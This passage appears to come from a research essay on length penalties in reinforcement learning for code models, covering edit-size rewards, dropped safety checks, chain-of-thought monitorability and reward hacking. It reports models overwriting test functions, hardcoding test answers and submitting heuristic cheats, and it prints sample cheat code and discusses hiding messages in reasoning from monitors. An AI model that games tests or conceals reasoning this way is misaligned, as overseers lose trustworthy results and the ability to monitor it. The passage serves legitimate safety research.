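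A very small penalty was enough for the 7B model's Python result, which used $\beta = 0.05$ and applied the penalty once 80% of the group was correct. Raising $\beta$ to 0.25 lowered both the pass rate (to 88.8%) and the minimal share (to 77.9%). The likely reason is that GRPO divides by the spread of rewards. When every repair in a group passes, only the edit penalty makes the rewards differ, so halving $\beta$ halves both the differences and the spread, leaving the advantages unchanged. $\beta$ matters only in groups that mix right and wrong repairs, where a high value makes their rewards less distinct.

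Editing habits also carried over between languages. After correctness-only training on Python, the share of the model's Verilog repairs that were minimal fell from 36.4% to 10.9%. Training on Python with the edit penalty raised that share instead. This supports the idea that brevity spreads beyond the training tasks, at least for ordinary unneeded code that serves no side objective.

*CROCODIL* (Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) examined models' taste in code as one source of unneeded code. Five language models wrote their own versions of Rust functions from public projects, then each made the same requested change to every version. The four models with public weights made smaller edits to their own code than to another model's in 14 of 16 pairings, although only seven of the differences were statistically significant. In one case, a model renamed the variable `tmp_dir` to `td` for no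 reason related to the task. A length penalty would reward that change because the new name is shorter.

Their remedy compares the model's edit with the one the project's human developer made:

$$R = \frac{1}{1 + \alpha D_m / D_h} \times R_{\text{exec}}, \qquad D = (\text{characters changed} + 1)(\text{lines changed} + 1)$$

$D_m$ is the size of the model's edit, $D_h$ is the size of the developer's edit, and $\alpha$ is 0.33. $R_{\text{exec}}$ gives 0.2 if the code compiles, up to 0.4 for tests that passed before and still pass, and up to 0.4 for tests the edit was supposed to fix. GRPO uses the product as its reward. If the developer changed 60 characters on two lines, $D_h$ is 61 × 3 = 183. A perfect edit of the same size gets a reward of about 0.75. A perfect edit that changes 120 characters on four lines has a $D_m$ of 605 and gets about 0.48.

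A model that returns the function unchanged receives almost no penalty for edit size. If that function still compiles and passes its old tests, the model scores about 0.6, which is higher than the score for a fully correct edit once $D_m$ is more than about twice $D_h$. The trained model returned the function unchanged in 19.94% of cases, which Zhong and colleagues attribute to the reward for small changes.

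Training made Olmo3 7B's edits smaller. Edit size was scaled for each task so that the smallest edit by any of seven model variants scored 0 and the largest scored 1. On functions written by Qwen3.5 35B, Olmo3 7B's average fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Part of the drop reflects edits that failed or were never made, since the average fell less, from 0.31 to 0.22, on tasks the model solved both before and after training. The share of edits that passed every test rose slightly, from 16.9% to 19.1%. That share fell only on functions Olmo3 7B had written itself, from 24.1% to 20.3%.

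In *BOOSTAPR* by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), the penalty enters at an earlier stage. They train a reward model to predict a score for each patch, and PPO then uses its predictions. The target score is

$$r^* = r_{\text{env}} + \gamma\, r_{\text{diff}}, \qquad r_{\text{diff}} = -\min\bigl(\eta\,|\Delta|,\; r_{\max}\bigr)$$

where $r_{\text{env}}$ depends on whether the patch applies and how many tests pass, $|\Delta|$ is the size of the edit, and $\gamma$ and $\eta$ are weights. The cap $r_{\max}$ stops a long but necessary repair from losing all its reward. It also makes everything past the cap free. If $\eta$ were 0.01 per line and $r_{\max}$ were 0.2, a 20-line patch would already pay the maximum, and a model could add another 180 lines at no further cost.

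A second reward model in the same system may work against the penalty. Li and colleagues train it to judge which changed lines deserve credit, and they treat every changed line in a passing patch as a good example, including any stray log message. The system raised the share of solved tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, from 17.8% to 40.7%. However, their main comparison adds the training stages one after another and doesn't isolate the edit penalty, so the gain doesn't show whether the penalty helped.

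### Measuring surplus against a known repair

Judging whether an edit is too large requires knowing how small it could have been. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) took 400 short Python problems from the BigCodeBench benchmark and inserted one or two small errors into each correct solution, such as a reversed comparison or a loop that stops one step early. They kept only the programs that then failed their tests. Undoing the inserted errors is therefore a known minimal repair. Half of these repairs change a single token, and none changes more than two lines.

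For a faulty program $B$, a minimal repair $G$ and a model's repair $M$, they define the excess as

$$e(M) = d(M, B) - d(G, B)$$

where $d$ is the Levenshtein distance counted in tokens and divided by the length of the longer program. An excess of zero means the model changed no more than it had to. They report it only for repairs that pass the tests.

One problem needed only a one-line correction. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, which checked the inputs, converted data types, handled missing values and resampled a curve. The one-line correction passes the same five tests. Zhu and colleagues gave the problem to 20 models, five times each. Among the models that passed every time, the median number of inserted lines ranged from 2 to 60, so passing did not require a large edit.

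Models also don't need to make oversized edits to repair code well. Across all 400 problems, Claude Opus 4.7 repaired 91.8% with an average excess of 0.070, while GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort repaired 82.3% with an average excess of 0.299. Larger models in one family did not consistently make smaller edits, and extra reasoning helped some models and hurt others.

To test whether the excess matters to programmers, three experienced developers compared 100 pairs of passing repairs without knowing which models had written them. Where the majority had a preference, they found the repair with the smaller excess easier to review in 94.8% of cases and more faithful to the original in 96.9%. A single annotator then examined 100 repairs with a high excess and judged that 79 contained unnecessary changes, 17 were reasonable alternative fixes and 4 were unclear. So a penalty on excess mostly falls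 on unnecessary changes, but perhaps one time in six it penalises a reasonable alternative.

Zhu and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 classify the surplus. Among 530 passing repairs with an excess of at least 0.5, 64.2% added broad checks or fallbacks and 63.2% solved the task again in a different way. The most worrying group is the 34.7% that changed the function's outputs or side effects while still passing the tests. One repair by GPT-5.5 wrote its measurements as a single block of JSON instead of the original's one record per line, which would break any program reading the old format.

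Changes of this sort are close to what an unspecified side objective would look like, and making edits smaller doesn't eliminate them. The researchers extended the labelling to all 8,195 passing repairs. Among those with an excess above zero but no more than 0.1, 17.9% still changed the function's behaviour in this way. Nearly a fifth of all the behaviour-changing repairs had an excess of 0.1 or less, calculated from the researchers' counts. These figures are rough, because five models that independently labelled a sample agreed only moderately on this category. But they fit the theory's prediction for substitutive changes, which need very little extra editing.

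### Asking for small edits and training for them

The simplest remedy is to ask the model to preserve the original code. Zhu and colleagues ended one version of the request with "Fix and complete my function" and another with the same words plus "but keep as much of the original code as possible". Averaged over 50 model settings, the added instruction lowered the excess from 0.195 to 0.131 and raised the share of successful repairs by 2.3 percentage points. It also cut added cognitive complexity, a measure of extra branching and nesting, by 26.6%. The excess fell from 0.299 to 0.159 for GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort but hardly changed for Claude Opus 4.7, which already made small edits.

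Instructions worked less well in other studies. When Ke and colleagues asked GPT-4 for minimal changes to Verilog programs, its share of minimal repairs rose from 2.3% to 22.1%, but its pass rate fell from 69.5% to 56.0%. Zhong and colleagues gave Olmo3 7B a detailed list of things to leave alone, but its edits stayed about the same size. Instructions also work only if the model follows them, which is uncertain when the model may have aims of its own.

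Zhu and colleagues therefore tried to train the preference into Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They inserted between one and ten errors into each of 4,141 training programs, had the model write 16 repairs for each, and gave every repair that passed the tests the reward

$$r(M) = 0.1 - 1.0 \cdot e(M)$$

A repair that failed the tests or wasn't valid Python got −0.2. The penalty for surplus tokens is harsh. For a 90-token function with a one-token error, the minimal repair scores 0.1. A repair that also adds 30 surplus tokens has an excess of about 0.25 and scores −0.15, so each surplus token lowers the score by about 0.008, eight times the weight of 0.001 in the earlier examples. A working repair with 40 surplus tokens scores lower than a broken one.

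This reward didn't teach the model to stop fixing bugs, as it could have, probably because a tiny correct repair always existed and earned more than any failure. The researchers tested the model on 20 kinds of error that were not in its training data and compared reinforcement learning with three alternatives: supervised training on the minimal repairs, supervised training on the model's own smallest passing repairs, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of repairs to train the model to prefer the smaller. Pass@1 in the table is the share of problems that the model solves in one attempt. The last column gives the change in score on LiveCodeBench, a general coding test.

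| Training method | Pass@1 on new kinds of error | Excess | General coding, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, minimal repairs | 0.458 | −0.008 | −14.9 |
| Supervised, own smallest repairs | 0.780 | 0.107 | −6.9 |
| DPO | 0.787 | 0.092 | −4.6 |
| Reinforcement learning with edit penalty | 0.782 | 0.050 | +0.6 |

Supervised training on the minimal repairs mostly taught the model to undo the particular errors it had seen. It solved 93.2% of problems with those errors, but less than half of problems with new ones. Reinforcement learning got about the same pass rate as DPO with roughly half the excess, and it didn't reduce general coding ability.

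To find out how much of this came from the penalty, the researchers repeated the reinforcement learning with a reward for correctness alone. That gave a Pass@1 of 0.735 and an excess of 0.189, so adding the penalty cut the excess by almost three quarters and also produced more working repairs. A reward for small edits alone, with no tests, did nearly as well as the full reward, at 0.775 and 0.070. The researchers attribute this to how they built the data: every bug has a tiny fix, so a reward for staying close to that fix is also a strong hint about the answer. The penalty would probably help correctness less, or harm it, on tasks that need a lot of new code, because it would not provide that hint.

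The trained 4B model also made smaller edits on real bugs. On single-function errors from Defects4J, a collection of faults from Java projects, its average excess fell from 0.114 to 0.060, while its pass rate went from 7.4% to 7.0%. Because the pass rates were so low, these averages rest on few repairs. In another variant, training only a small set of add-on weights gave almost the same result as full training. The researchers conclude that minimal editing is more a matter of style than a new skill. If so, a model could learn the style and still keep its existing objectives.

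The measure removes comments before counting, so it would not penalise a model for adding the "correct code" comment that misled the judges tested by Moon and colleagues. A model under pressure could learn to exploit this.

### Surplus code and hidden aims

These studies measure surplus output that models produce by habit, which is the easiest kind to suppress because it usually earns no reward. None of them plants a side objective in a model and then tries to remove it with a length penalty. The results are therefore weak evidence about additions that a flawed reward favours, and weaker still about additions that a model makes only when it infers that training is over.

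The four studies of code also deal only with changes to existing programs, most of them single functions. Zhu and colleagues explicitly exclude new features and code written from scratch, where there is no original to compare against and a developer has to count length instead. The studies that do penalise length count reasoning text along with the answer. A penalty on the length of newly written code therefore has less direct evidence than the number of published penalties suggests.

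Researchers could test this theory directly on the model that Sheshadri and colleagues rebuilt. They could continue its training on ordinary programming tasks, with and without a length penalty, and count each habit before and after. If the theory is right, the penalty should make the redundant HTML wrappers rarer, leave the camelCase names about as common, and make `SELECT *` more common. They could also keep one kind of task, such as web pages, out of the penalised training. If the wrappers persisted there and vanished everywhere else, the penalty would have suppressed the habit only where it applied.

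## What useful things does a length penalty remove?

A length penalty applies to input validation, error handling, comments and helper functions just as much as to the redundant HTML wrappers. Slack is whatever a solution contains beyond the shortest one that passes the same checks, so it includes any safety check that no test exercises.

Suppose the model adds two lines inside the loop of the order-totalling function:

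```python
        if order["quantity"] < 0:
            raise ValueError("negative quantity")
```

The lines take about 20 tokens, which lowers the reward by 0.02 at $\lambda = 0.001$. None of the three tests contains a negative quantity, so the lines add no reward to offset the penalty, and training discourages them as it would a log message.

Whether that is a loss depends on where the orders come from, although the function, the tests and the penalty are the same either way. If a database has already rejected negative quantities, the check is redundant. If the orders come straight from a web form, the check may be the only thing that stops a customer from ordering three books at £10 and then minus two more, and owing £10 instead of £30.

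Some code that looks defensive does harm. Writing `order.get("price", 0)` instead of `order["price"]` prevents a crash when an order has no price, but the customer then gets the goods for free and nobody learns of the fault. Many of the oversized repairs that Zhu and colleagues examined added broad checks or fallbacks, and some of those probably should have been removed. As a rough rule, a check that stops the program on bad input protects something, while a fallback that continues with an invented value often hides a fault. In this example the fallback adds only about three tokens and a check would add 20, so the penalty mostly discourages the check, even though it is the better choice.

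There is little direct evidence on how often shortening removes useful checks. In *ShortCoder*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) state that 23% of optimized solutions to HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, lack essential boundary checks or documentation strings. They cite no study for the figure, and it combines missing checks with missing documentation strings, which are much less serious.

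### The Debian random number fault

A well-known security failure shows how much can depend on one short line. OpenSSL is a library that many programs use for encryption, and Debian is a version of Linux that distributes its own copy of it. Valgrind, a tool for finding memory errors, warned that OpenSSL was reading memory that might never have been filled. Debian silenced the warnings by removing two lines. Schneier on Security's *Random Number Bug in Debian Linux* (2008) reproduces them, and apart from a comment they are identical:

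```c
MD_Update(&m,buf,j);
```

Edge (2008), in *Debian vulnerability has widespread effects*, explains what each line did. OpenSSL generates random numbers from a pool of unpredictable data. One line added the old contents of a buffer to the pool just before OpenSSL filled that buffer with random output, and removing it might have made the numbers marginally less random. The other line was in the function that adds data to the pool, and without it effectively no randomness got in.

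The random numbers became predictable, and so did the keys made from them, including keys for logging in to remote computers. Edge infers from a program for detecting the weak keys that the pool held only about 18 bits of randomness, or 260,000 possibilities, few enough for an attacker to try them all. Weimer (2008), in *[SECURITY] [DSA 1571-1] New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator*, dates the first faulty version to 17 September 2006. Debian announced the fault on 13 May 2008, almost twenty months later.

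Each line has 20 characters, so a length penalty would give the same reward for deleting either one. Ordinary tests would probably have missed the damage, because programs could still encrypt and decrypt with the weak keys. Even a search for repeated keys could have failed. A reader's comment under Edge's article quotes the security project Metasploit, which generated the possible keys by trying every process ID, the number an operating system gives a running program, up to 32,767. A single computer usually assigns these IDs in order, so it would make thousands of different keys before repeating one. Comparing keys from different computers would have worked much better. If every process ID were equally likely, about 210 keys of the same type would give an even chance of a match.

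According to the comments under the same article, the Debian maintainer asked on OpenSSL's mailing list about removing the lines and said he didn't know how this would affect the random numbers. A reply favoured removal if it helped with debugging. Nobody at Debian was trying to shorten the code, but the maintainer had a reason to delete lines whose purpose he didn't understand. Similarly, a length penalty gives a model a reason to delete any line it writes.

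A length penalty also gives the model a reason not to write protective lines, such as input checks. The Heartbleed flaw, which entered OpenSSL in 2012 and became public in 2014, came from a failure to validate input properly and let attackers read private memory.

### What penalised models left out

The best evidence of what models drop under a length penalty comes from the study by Feron and his co-author. They trained two small models, Nemotron-Nano-8B and Qwen3-4B, the latter on about 2,400 maths problems. They borrowed their reward formula from *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* and also examined that paper's penalised versions of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Most of their tests used a model trained for 100 steps at a penalty strength of $\alpha = 0.4$, and the most compressed version was trained for 60 more steps at 0.6. They cut output to about 15% of its original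 length, and in their checks accuracy on a recent maths competition held up.

The researchers then gave Qwen3-4B a refactoring task (reorganising code without changing what it does). The model had to take a class, which is a group of related functions called methods, turn one method into a standalone function, update any code that used it and return the whole program. They ran each problem 50 times. On two of the problems, the penalised model did much worse than before. It wrote the new function correctly, but often stopped copying out the class when it reached the place where the extracted method had been.

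None of the missing methods needed a change. When the researchers reordered the class so that a later method did need one, performance fully recovered. They conclude that the model makes all the critical changes and skips only the copying of existing text. This describes the model's behaviour fairly but understates the problem, because the request was for the full program, and a tool that replaced the old file with the answer would delete every method after the gap. The model's reasoning also did not mention the omission, and a second language model that read the reasoning for signs of it could not detect it.

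The other shortcut affected checking. The researchers asked each model to count the spelling mistakes in a 2,500-token text that contained one, "independant". The original model went through the text word by word and was right 94% of the time. After 100 steps at $\alpha = 0.4$, accuracy fell to 84%. In half of the failures, the model went paragraph by paragraph from the start and found no mistakes. Telling it to work step by step restored the word-by-word check. With 100 attempts per model, the researchers put the difference at 2.3 standard deviations. This is suggestive but not conclusive, particularly because they chose the task to look for shortcuts.

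Both results concern omission, and neither involves a safety check. The refactoring result is still worrying for defensive code. The model left out what the immediate request did not require it to change, and it could omit an untested safety check for the same reason.

The penalised training contained no code, so the habit must have spread from maths. Wu (2026) likewise found in *The Art of Efficient Reasoning* that a learned preference for short output generalizes across subjects and levels of difficulty. This generalization helps reduce clutter in code that training never covered, but it also means developers can't confine the omissions to tasks where they have checked that omissions are harmless.

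Feron and his co-author found few other changes. On 100 real chat requests, they found no notable increase in invented facts, confusion, rudeness or missing information, as judged by a language model. On 2,500 requests for help with fraud or deception, the penalised models gave curt refusals more often and explained their refusals less often. Their willingness to help changed only slightly, rising in some models and falling in others.

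### Shorter reasoning and monitoring

If the penalty also counts reasoning, it may remove something overseers rely on. Developers can read a model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, at OpenAI, list length penalties among the reasons to expect this to get harder. They define monitorability as how accurately a monitor, usually another language model, can predict some property of a model's behaviour, and they score it as

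$$\text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

where TPR is the share of cases with the property that the monitor catches and TNR is the share of cases without it that the monitor clears. Random guessing scores 0.25. In one of their examples a model faces an impossible coding task, so passing the tests proves that it cheated. One sample of reasoning openly considers a trick and calls it "arguably cheating". Another cheats without any mention of it.

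Longer reasoning generally scored higher, and monitors that saw only short reasoning, or only the model's actions, did quite badly. But this compares models reasoning at different levels of effort, so it doesn't isolate the effect of training with a length penalty.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, wants models to babble freely, because he worries that a model that learns to choose its words carefully may also learn to choose words that avoid suspicion. Lukas Finnveden has pointed out the counterargument that long reasoning has more room for hidden messages. To hide a 200-bit password in 3,000 tokens, a model needs to encode one bit in every 15 tokens. If a penalty cuts the reasoning to 450 tokens, the model needs to encode almost one bit in every two tokens, which is harder to do without producing odd text. But odd text may not stand out. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains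 of Thought* reports that models such as DeepSeek's R1 often mix nonsensical phrases and random words into their reasoning before giving a coherent answer. R1 reportedly had no length penalty, so reasoning can become hard to read without one.

Feron and his co-author tested whether reasoning becomes less informative. They asked 5,000 questions with and without a hint, such as a Stanford professor's supposed opinion, and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. The penalised versions of all three models were more likely to acknowledge the hint, and the difference grew with the strength of the penalty.

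Feron and his co-author say that *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* reported the opposite. They attribute the disagreement mainly to scoring. The earlier work searched the reasoning for words such as "professor", so a model that mentioned the hint and then claimed to ignore it counted as honest. Feron and his co-author used a language model to judge whether the reasoning presented the hint as a cause of the answer. When they counted mentions instead, and put the hint in the right place in the question, they roughly reproduced the earlier numbers.

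Shorter answers alone don't account for the increase. For Qwen3-4B at the strongest penalty, about 59% of the increase remained after adjusting for the change in answer length. The penalised models were also more likely to admit using the hint when asked afterwards, even when the original model had written the reasoning.

This is decent evidence that a length penalty need not make reasoning less candid, but it addresses only part of the concern. A model loses nothing by admitting to a hint, and these small models had nothing to conceal. The study didn't test for encoded reasoning, and the researchers think a stronger penalty might reverse the increase. In their one test with code, the reasoning gave no sign of the missing methods.

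A developer concerned about side objectives in code already has good reason to exclude the model's reasoning from the length penalty, and this avoids most of the problem. Excluding it should also help training, since Yuan, Xie and colleagues warn in *Shorten After You're Right* that naive length penalties on reasoning can make training unstable and discourage exploration. But Wu's result suggests that a model trained to write shorter code could shorten its reasoning anyway.

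### Gaming the count

A model can also reduce its measured length without writing a simpler program. Here is the order-totalling function on one line:

```python
def totals_by_customer(orders): return {c: sum(o["price"] * o["quantity"] for o in orders if o["customer"] == c and o["status"] != "cancelled") for c in {o["customer"] for o in orders if o["status"] != "cancelled"}}
```

The shorter version returns the same totals. Under a penalty on lines of code, it would count as a 90% reduction, although the number of tokens falls far less. But it is harder to read, and much slower on large inputs because it goes through the whole list of orders again for every customer. With 100,000 orders from 10,000 customers, that means about a billion steps instead of 100,000.

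A model can save tokens without writing dense code. Liu and colleagues wrote ten rules for shortening Python and fine-tuned CodeLlama-7B, an open coding model, on 828 pairs of original and shortened programs. The average length of its HumanEval solutions fell 18.1%, from 198 tokens to 162, and it solved more of the problems. One rule opens files in a `with` statement, which makes code safer as well as shorter because the file closes automatically even if an error occurs. Other rules need care. Turning `a = 1` and `b = 1` into `a = b = 1` is harmless for numbers, but doing the same with two empty lists would create a single list with two names, so an item added to `a` would also appear in `b`.

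Liu and colleagues claim that their method significantly improves readability, but their results don't support this. Four developers scored solutions to 50 problems, and the trained model got 2.70 for comprehensibility and 2.71 for clarity. The original model, prompted with the shortening rules, got 2.70 and 2.72. Every alternative in the comparison also came from a prompt for shorter code, so the scores don't measure how shortening affects readability. Elsewhere, Liu and colleagues accept that there can be a trade-off between brevity and readability, and say that SimPy, a compressed form of Python designed for language models, severely harms readability.

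Moving the work elsewhere is potentially more serious. If the model replaces the function's body with a call to an outside package, the count might fall from 90 tokens to 15, but the program would then depend on code that may be far longer and that nobody on the project has read. The model could also put the logic in a configuration file, a database query or any other file that the counting script skips. At the extreme, one line could download a program from the internet and run it, so even a long and elaborate side objective would add just a couple of dozen tokens to the count.

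This also gets around the coding theorem's limit on choice. In $K(x|y)$, the input $y$ has to include everything the program can read. If that covers an entire package library or the internet, a very short program can select from an enormous range of behaviour. Developers therefore have to count every file the model creates or changes towards the length, and either block new dependencies and network access or review them separately.

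### Changing what counts

Measuring length by the number of nodes in the syntax tree would remove the reward for dense formatting. The syntax tree is the structure Python builds when it reads a program, with a node for each operation, name and constant. The ten-line function has 48 nodes and the one-line version has 49, leaving out the markers that record whether the program is reading or writing a variable. Shortening a variable name from `tmp_dir` to `td` doesn't change the count either. But a piece of text counts as one node however long it is, and Python can run text as code, so the model could hide a whole program in a single node. Long names would also go unpenalised, which would give the model more room to encode a message in them.

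The tree also ignores comments, so the penalty doesn't discourage useful explanations. It doesn't discourage misleading ones either, such as the "correct code" comment that swayed the judges tested by Moon and colleagues. Because comments add nothing to the measured length, $n$ is zero and no penalty weight can cancel what a misleading comment gains.

Exempting test files is sensible for a similar reason, because a model penalised for the length of its tests will write fewer of them. However, tests run on developers' computers and build servers, often with access to passwords and private code, so code serving a side objective could do real damage from an exempt file.

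The most dependable way to keep security checks is to test for them. If the developers add a test with a negative quantity, a function with the check passes and gets a reward of about 0.89 at $\lambda = 0.001$. A function without it fails and gets −0.09, so leaving out the check to save 20 tokens no longer increases the reward. The model could still write a check of about the same length that rejects only the exact value in the test, so the tests need to vary their inputs.

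Someone also has to think of each check in advance. A length penalty appeals to developers because they can use it without listing the bad things a model might add. To use it safely, though, they have to identify the useful things the model might leave out, and nobody had identified that second Debian line as important.

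## What do results on short benchmark problems show?

A length penalty looks strongest on small functions, which are also the easiest to list the necessary checks for in advance. The log message makes the ten-line order-totalling function a third longer. Correct solutions to such a small task don't vary much in length, so training can identify the extra code quickly. Most of the encouraging results so far, including those on over-editing, come from problems of roughly this size.

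The penalty is also least needed on short problems, because a programmer can read ten lines in a minute and would probably notice one that sends customer totals to an outside server. If nobody reads the code, perhaps because a company generates thousands of small functions a day, the tests and the penalty are the only protection. In that case, if the tests are weak, the penalty can make things worse.

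### When the shortest passing program is a cheat

Suppose the three tests for the order-totalling function use an empty list, two orders from Ann that come to 35, and three orders from Ben, one of them cancelled, that come to 12. A model that knows this can store the answers and look them up by the number of orders:

```python
def totals_by_customer(orders):
    return {0: {}, 2: {"Ann": 35}, 3: {"Ben": 12}}[len(orders)]
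```

This function passes every test, but it bills Ann 35 for any two orders, no matter who placed them, and crashes on a list of four. It takes about 40 tokens, while a function that solves the problem takes 90.

At $\lambda = 0.001$, the cheat receives a reward of 0.96 and the honest function 0.91. Both programs pass, so the cheat scores higher at any positive $\lambda$. In a group of one cheat and seven honest solutions, the cheat gets an advantage of +0.05 and each honest solution gets about −0.007. Since all eight pass, only the length penalty trains the model to cheat here.

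With enough tests, the honest function becomes shorter than the lookup table. Each stored answer adds about ten tokens, so a table for $k$ tests takes roughly $10 + 10k$ tokens. The table matches the honest function's 90 tokens at eight tests, and the penalty favours the honest function from the ninth test onwards. Short answers such as "yes" and "no" raise the number of tests needed, while long answers lower it.

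The model also needs the expected answers before it can write a program that stores them. If it can't see the tests, it has to infer the answers from which solutions earn a reward, which is much harder. But if the program can open the test file, it can look up the answers instead of storing them, and the function that does this is about as short for a thousand tests as for three.

### Overwriting the test function

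A model can also replace the tests instead of passing them. *Mitigating reward hacking through RL training interventions*, a funding page on Manifund, describes a training environment in which Qwen3-4B learned to do this without being prompted to. The tasks were 992 medium and hard problems from the programming exercise website LeetCode. The training software checked each solution by calling a function named `run_tests()`, so a solution could replace the real function by defining its own with the same name. The prompt mentioned the function's name but didn't point out the loophole.

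Before training, the model cheated or tried to cheat in 0.09% of its answers. In every run the researchers observed, it learned to cheat within about 80 to 100 training steps. On separate evaluation problems, about 79% of the trained models' responses failed the real tests but passed their own replacement tests. Another 14% solved the problem correctly but still replaced the test function.

The researchers didn't try a length penalty, so what it would have done is an inference, but the token counts point in a clear direction. One of the problems asks for the median of two sorted lists. A minimal cheat looks like this:

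```python
class Solution:
    def findMedianSortedArrays(self, nums1: List[int], nums2: List[int]) -> float:
        return 0

def run_tests():
    pass
```

Excluding the first two lines, which every solution needs, the cheat takes about a dozen tokens. An honest solution that joins the lists, sorts them and picks the middle takes about 40. The problem requires a faster method, which might take 200, so unless a test measures speed, a penalty would also favour the slow honest solution over the required one.

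When the model replaces the test function but also answers correctly, as in the 14%, the replacement is unnecessary code and a length penalty would discourage it. But once the tests are replaced, the correct answer is unnecessary too, and it is much longer, so the penalty would push the model to drop the answer and keep the cheat. Even without a penalty, some runs moved that way towards the end of training, as correct answers with a replaced test function gave way to cheating without a correct answer.

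The cheats weren't always minimal in practice. Some responses stored the answers to a few tests and checked only those, and others wrote false tests that agreed with a wrong solution. In one run, the researchers used a language model as a judge and discarded the responses it flagged as cheating. The average response grew to more than 1,000 tokens, and the judge was less accurate on long responses. A length penalty might have helped there by discouraging responses long enough to get past the judge.

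It is less clear how readily other models would learn to cheat. One user who ran the published code saw almost no cheating, although another writes on Manifund that the result replicates. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that, across many variations of reinforcement learning for code, models learned to cheat very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits.

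### Coding agents with the tests in reach

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EVILGENIE*, measured the rate of cheating in finished products rather than in models still in training. They gave three coding agents 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench. Each agent worked in a folder containing the problem, a file for its solution, the testing script and most of the tests, and could read or edit all of them. They held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, without telling the agents.

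They counted three kinds of misbehaviour. An agent could hardcode the answers, either by writing them into the program or by reading them from the test file. It could tamper with the tests. It could also submit what they call a heuristic solution, which has some real structure but doesn't solve the problem in general. In one such solution, Claude Code tried every possibility for inputs up to 3 and printed 0 for anything larger, with a comment that most of the large tests probably had that answer.

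The table gives the number of cases on the 145 problems with sound tests, calculated from the published percentages.

| Behaviour | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardcoded answers | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Changed the tests before running them | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Heuristic solution | 1 | 30 | 0 |

Gemini CLI also deleted the test files five times after finishing, which Gabor and colleagues think is probably a habit of tidying up.

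On the other nine problems, the tests rejected some valid answers or broke the problem's own rules. For example, one problem has infinitely many correct answers for the input 1, but its tests accept only the pair (20250126, 1). Across the nine, Codex hardcoded answers four times, Claude Code three times and Gemini CLI twice. Nine problems are too few to rank the agents, but the rates of hardcoding are far higher than on the sound problems. This suggests that agents cheat mostly when an honest solution can't pass or is very hard to find, and that length has little to do with it.

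The study used agents from 2025 and had no length penalty. A penalty's effect would have depended on the kind of cheating. Hardcoding answers takes more code as tests are added, so the penalty would grow. A heuristic is usually shorter than a proper algorithm for a hard problem, so the penalty favours the heuristic whenever it passes the tests. Tampering with the tests adds no penalty unless the developers also count edits to the test files.

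Only seven of Claude Code's 33 hardcoded or heuristic solutions passed the visible tests, so most wouldn't have earned a reward. In training, though, the update would have made those seven more likely.

### How often tests accept wrong programs

A wrong program can pass without any cheating if no test exposes the mistake. Automatic repair tools had this problem before language models took over the work. *DeepDebug* (2021) reports that ten such tools, tried on one-line faults in classic algorithms, found a genuine fix for just seven functions. For another nine, they found only false fixes, which passed the tests but were wrong.

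People quote a higher figure for language models. He, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *HARDTESTGEN*, write that 60% of the programs that pass the tests in APPS, a large collection of programming problems, are wrong. This figure almost certainly comes from Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*. They took 50 random problems whose tests one of their smaller models had passed and checked one passing solution to each by hand. They found that 60% were wrong on APPS and 30% on HumanEval, whose problems are simpler and have about eight tests each.

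The 60% figure comes from 50 solutions, so sampling error alone could put the true rate anywhere from about 46% to 74%. The model also had 10,000 attempts at each APPS problem, which gives a wrong program many chances to pass the tests, so the figure is weak evidence about a strong model's first attempt. He and his co-authors also report that 46% of passing programs in another dataset, CodeContests, are correct but too slow. In the 2022 paper, that 46% includes the 4% that are wrong, so the correct but slow share is about 42%.

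The newer measurements in *HARDTESTGEN* are more useful. The researchers had language models write ten programs for each of 1,253 competition problems and got a reliable verdict on every program from the competition website or its official tests. They compared these verdicts with the results from an older set of tests, TACO, and their own set, HardTests. The table gives the share of programs passing each set that were in fact wrong or too slow.

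| Programs by | TACO tests | HardTests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 39% | 21% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, hardest problems | 82% | 44% |
| GPT-4o, hardest problems | 37% | 18% |

The stronger model's passing programs are much more reliable, and passing programs for the hardest problems are much less reliable than average. Recent error rates elsewhere are even lower. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) found 4 bad repairs (1.85%) among 216 that passed LiveCodeBench's tests but differed from the known fix. It also cites an error rate of 6.5% for newly written code, from a sample of 101.

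Even a low rate of wrong programs passing the tests matters in training, because these errors aren't random. Zhang (2026) points out in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* that a weak set of tests accepts the same wrong programs every time. Random errors would largely average out over a long run, but a wrong program that always passes is consistently rewarded. If it is also shorter than the correct program, as a slow brute-force method often is, a length penalty gives it the higher reward.

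### What better checking fixes

Developers can keep some tests hidden from the model, which defeats a program that merely hardcodes the visible answers. In *EVILGENIE*, hidden tests caught four of the seven Claude Code solutions mentioned above. The other three were heuristics that passed everything, because the tests for that problem were badly distributed and the hidden ones came from the same pool. Hidden tests also raised a few false alarms when a legitimate solution was too slow or missed one unusual case. Gabor and colleagues found that a language model reading the code was better than hidden tests at spotting cheats on the sound problems. Hidden tests stop a program from overwriting the test function only if they run somewhere the program can't reach.

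Stronger tests address wrong programs more directly. In *OJBench* (2025), every model's score falls as the number of test cases grows, so some of the programs that pass a small set are wrong. But adding tests isn't enough by itself. When He and colleagues only asked GPT-4o to write test inputs, 58% of the 7B model's programs that passed were wrong. In their full method, they also ask for plausible but flawed solutions and then for inputs that would break them, which costs about 23 cents per problem.

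It also needs correct programs written by people to supply the expected outputs. Competition websites have these, but a company asking for a new function usually doesn't. The tests in *AetherCode* (2025) meet a stricter standard, since they accept all the correct solutions in its collection and reject all the incorrect ones. This is good evidence that the tests catch familiar mistakes, but a model penalised for long code may make a mistake that isn't in the collection.

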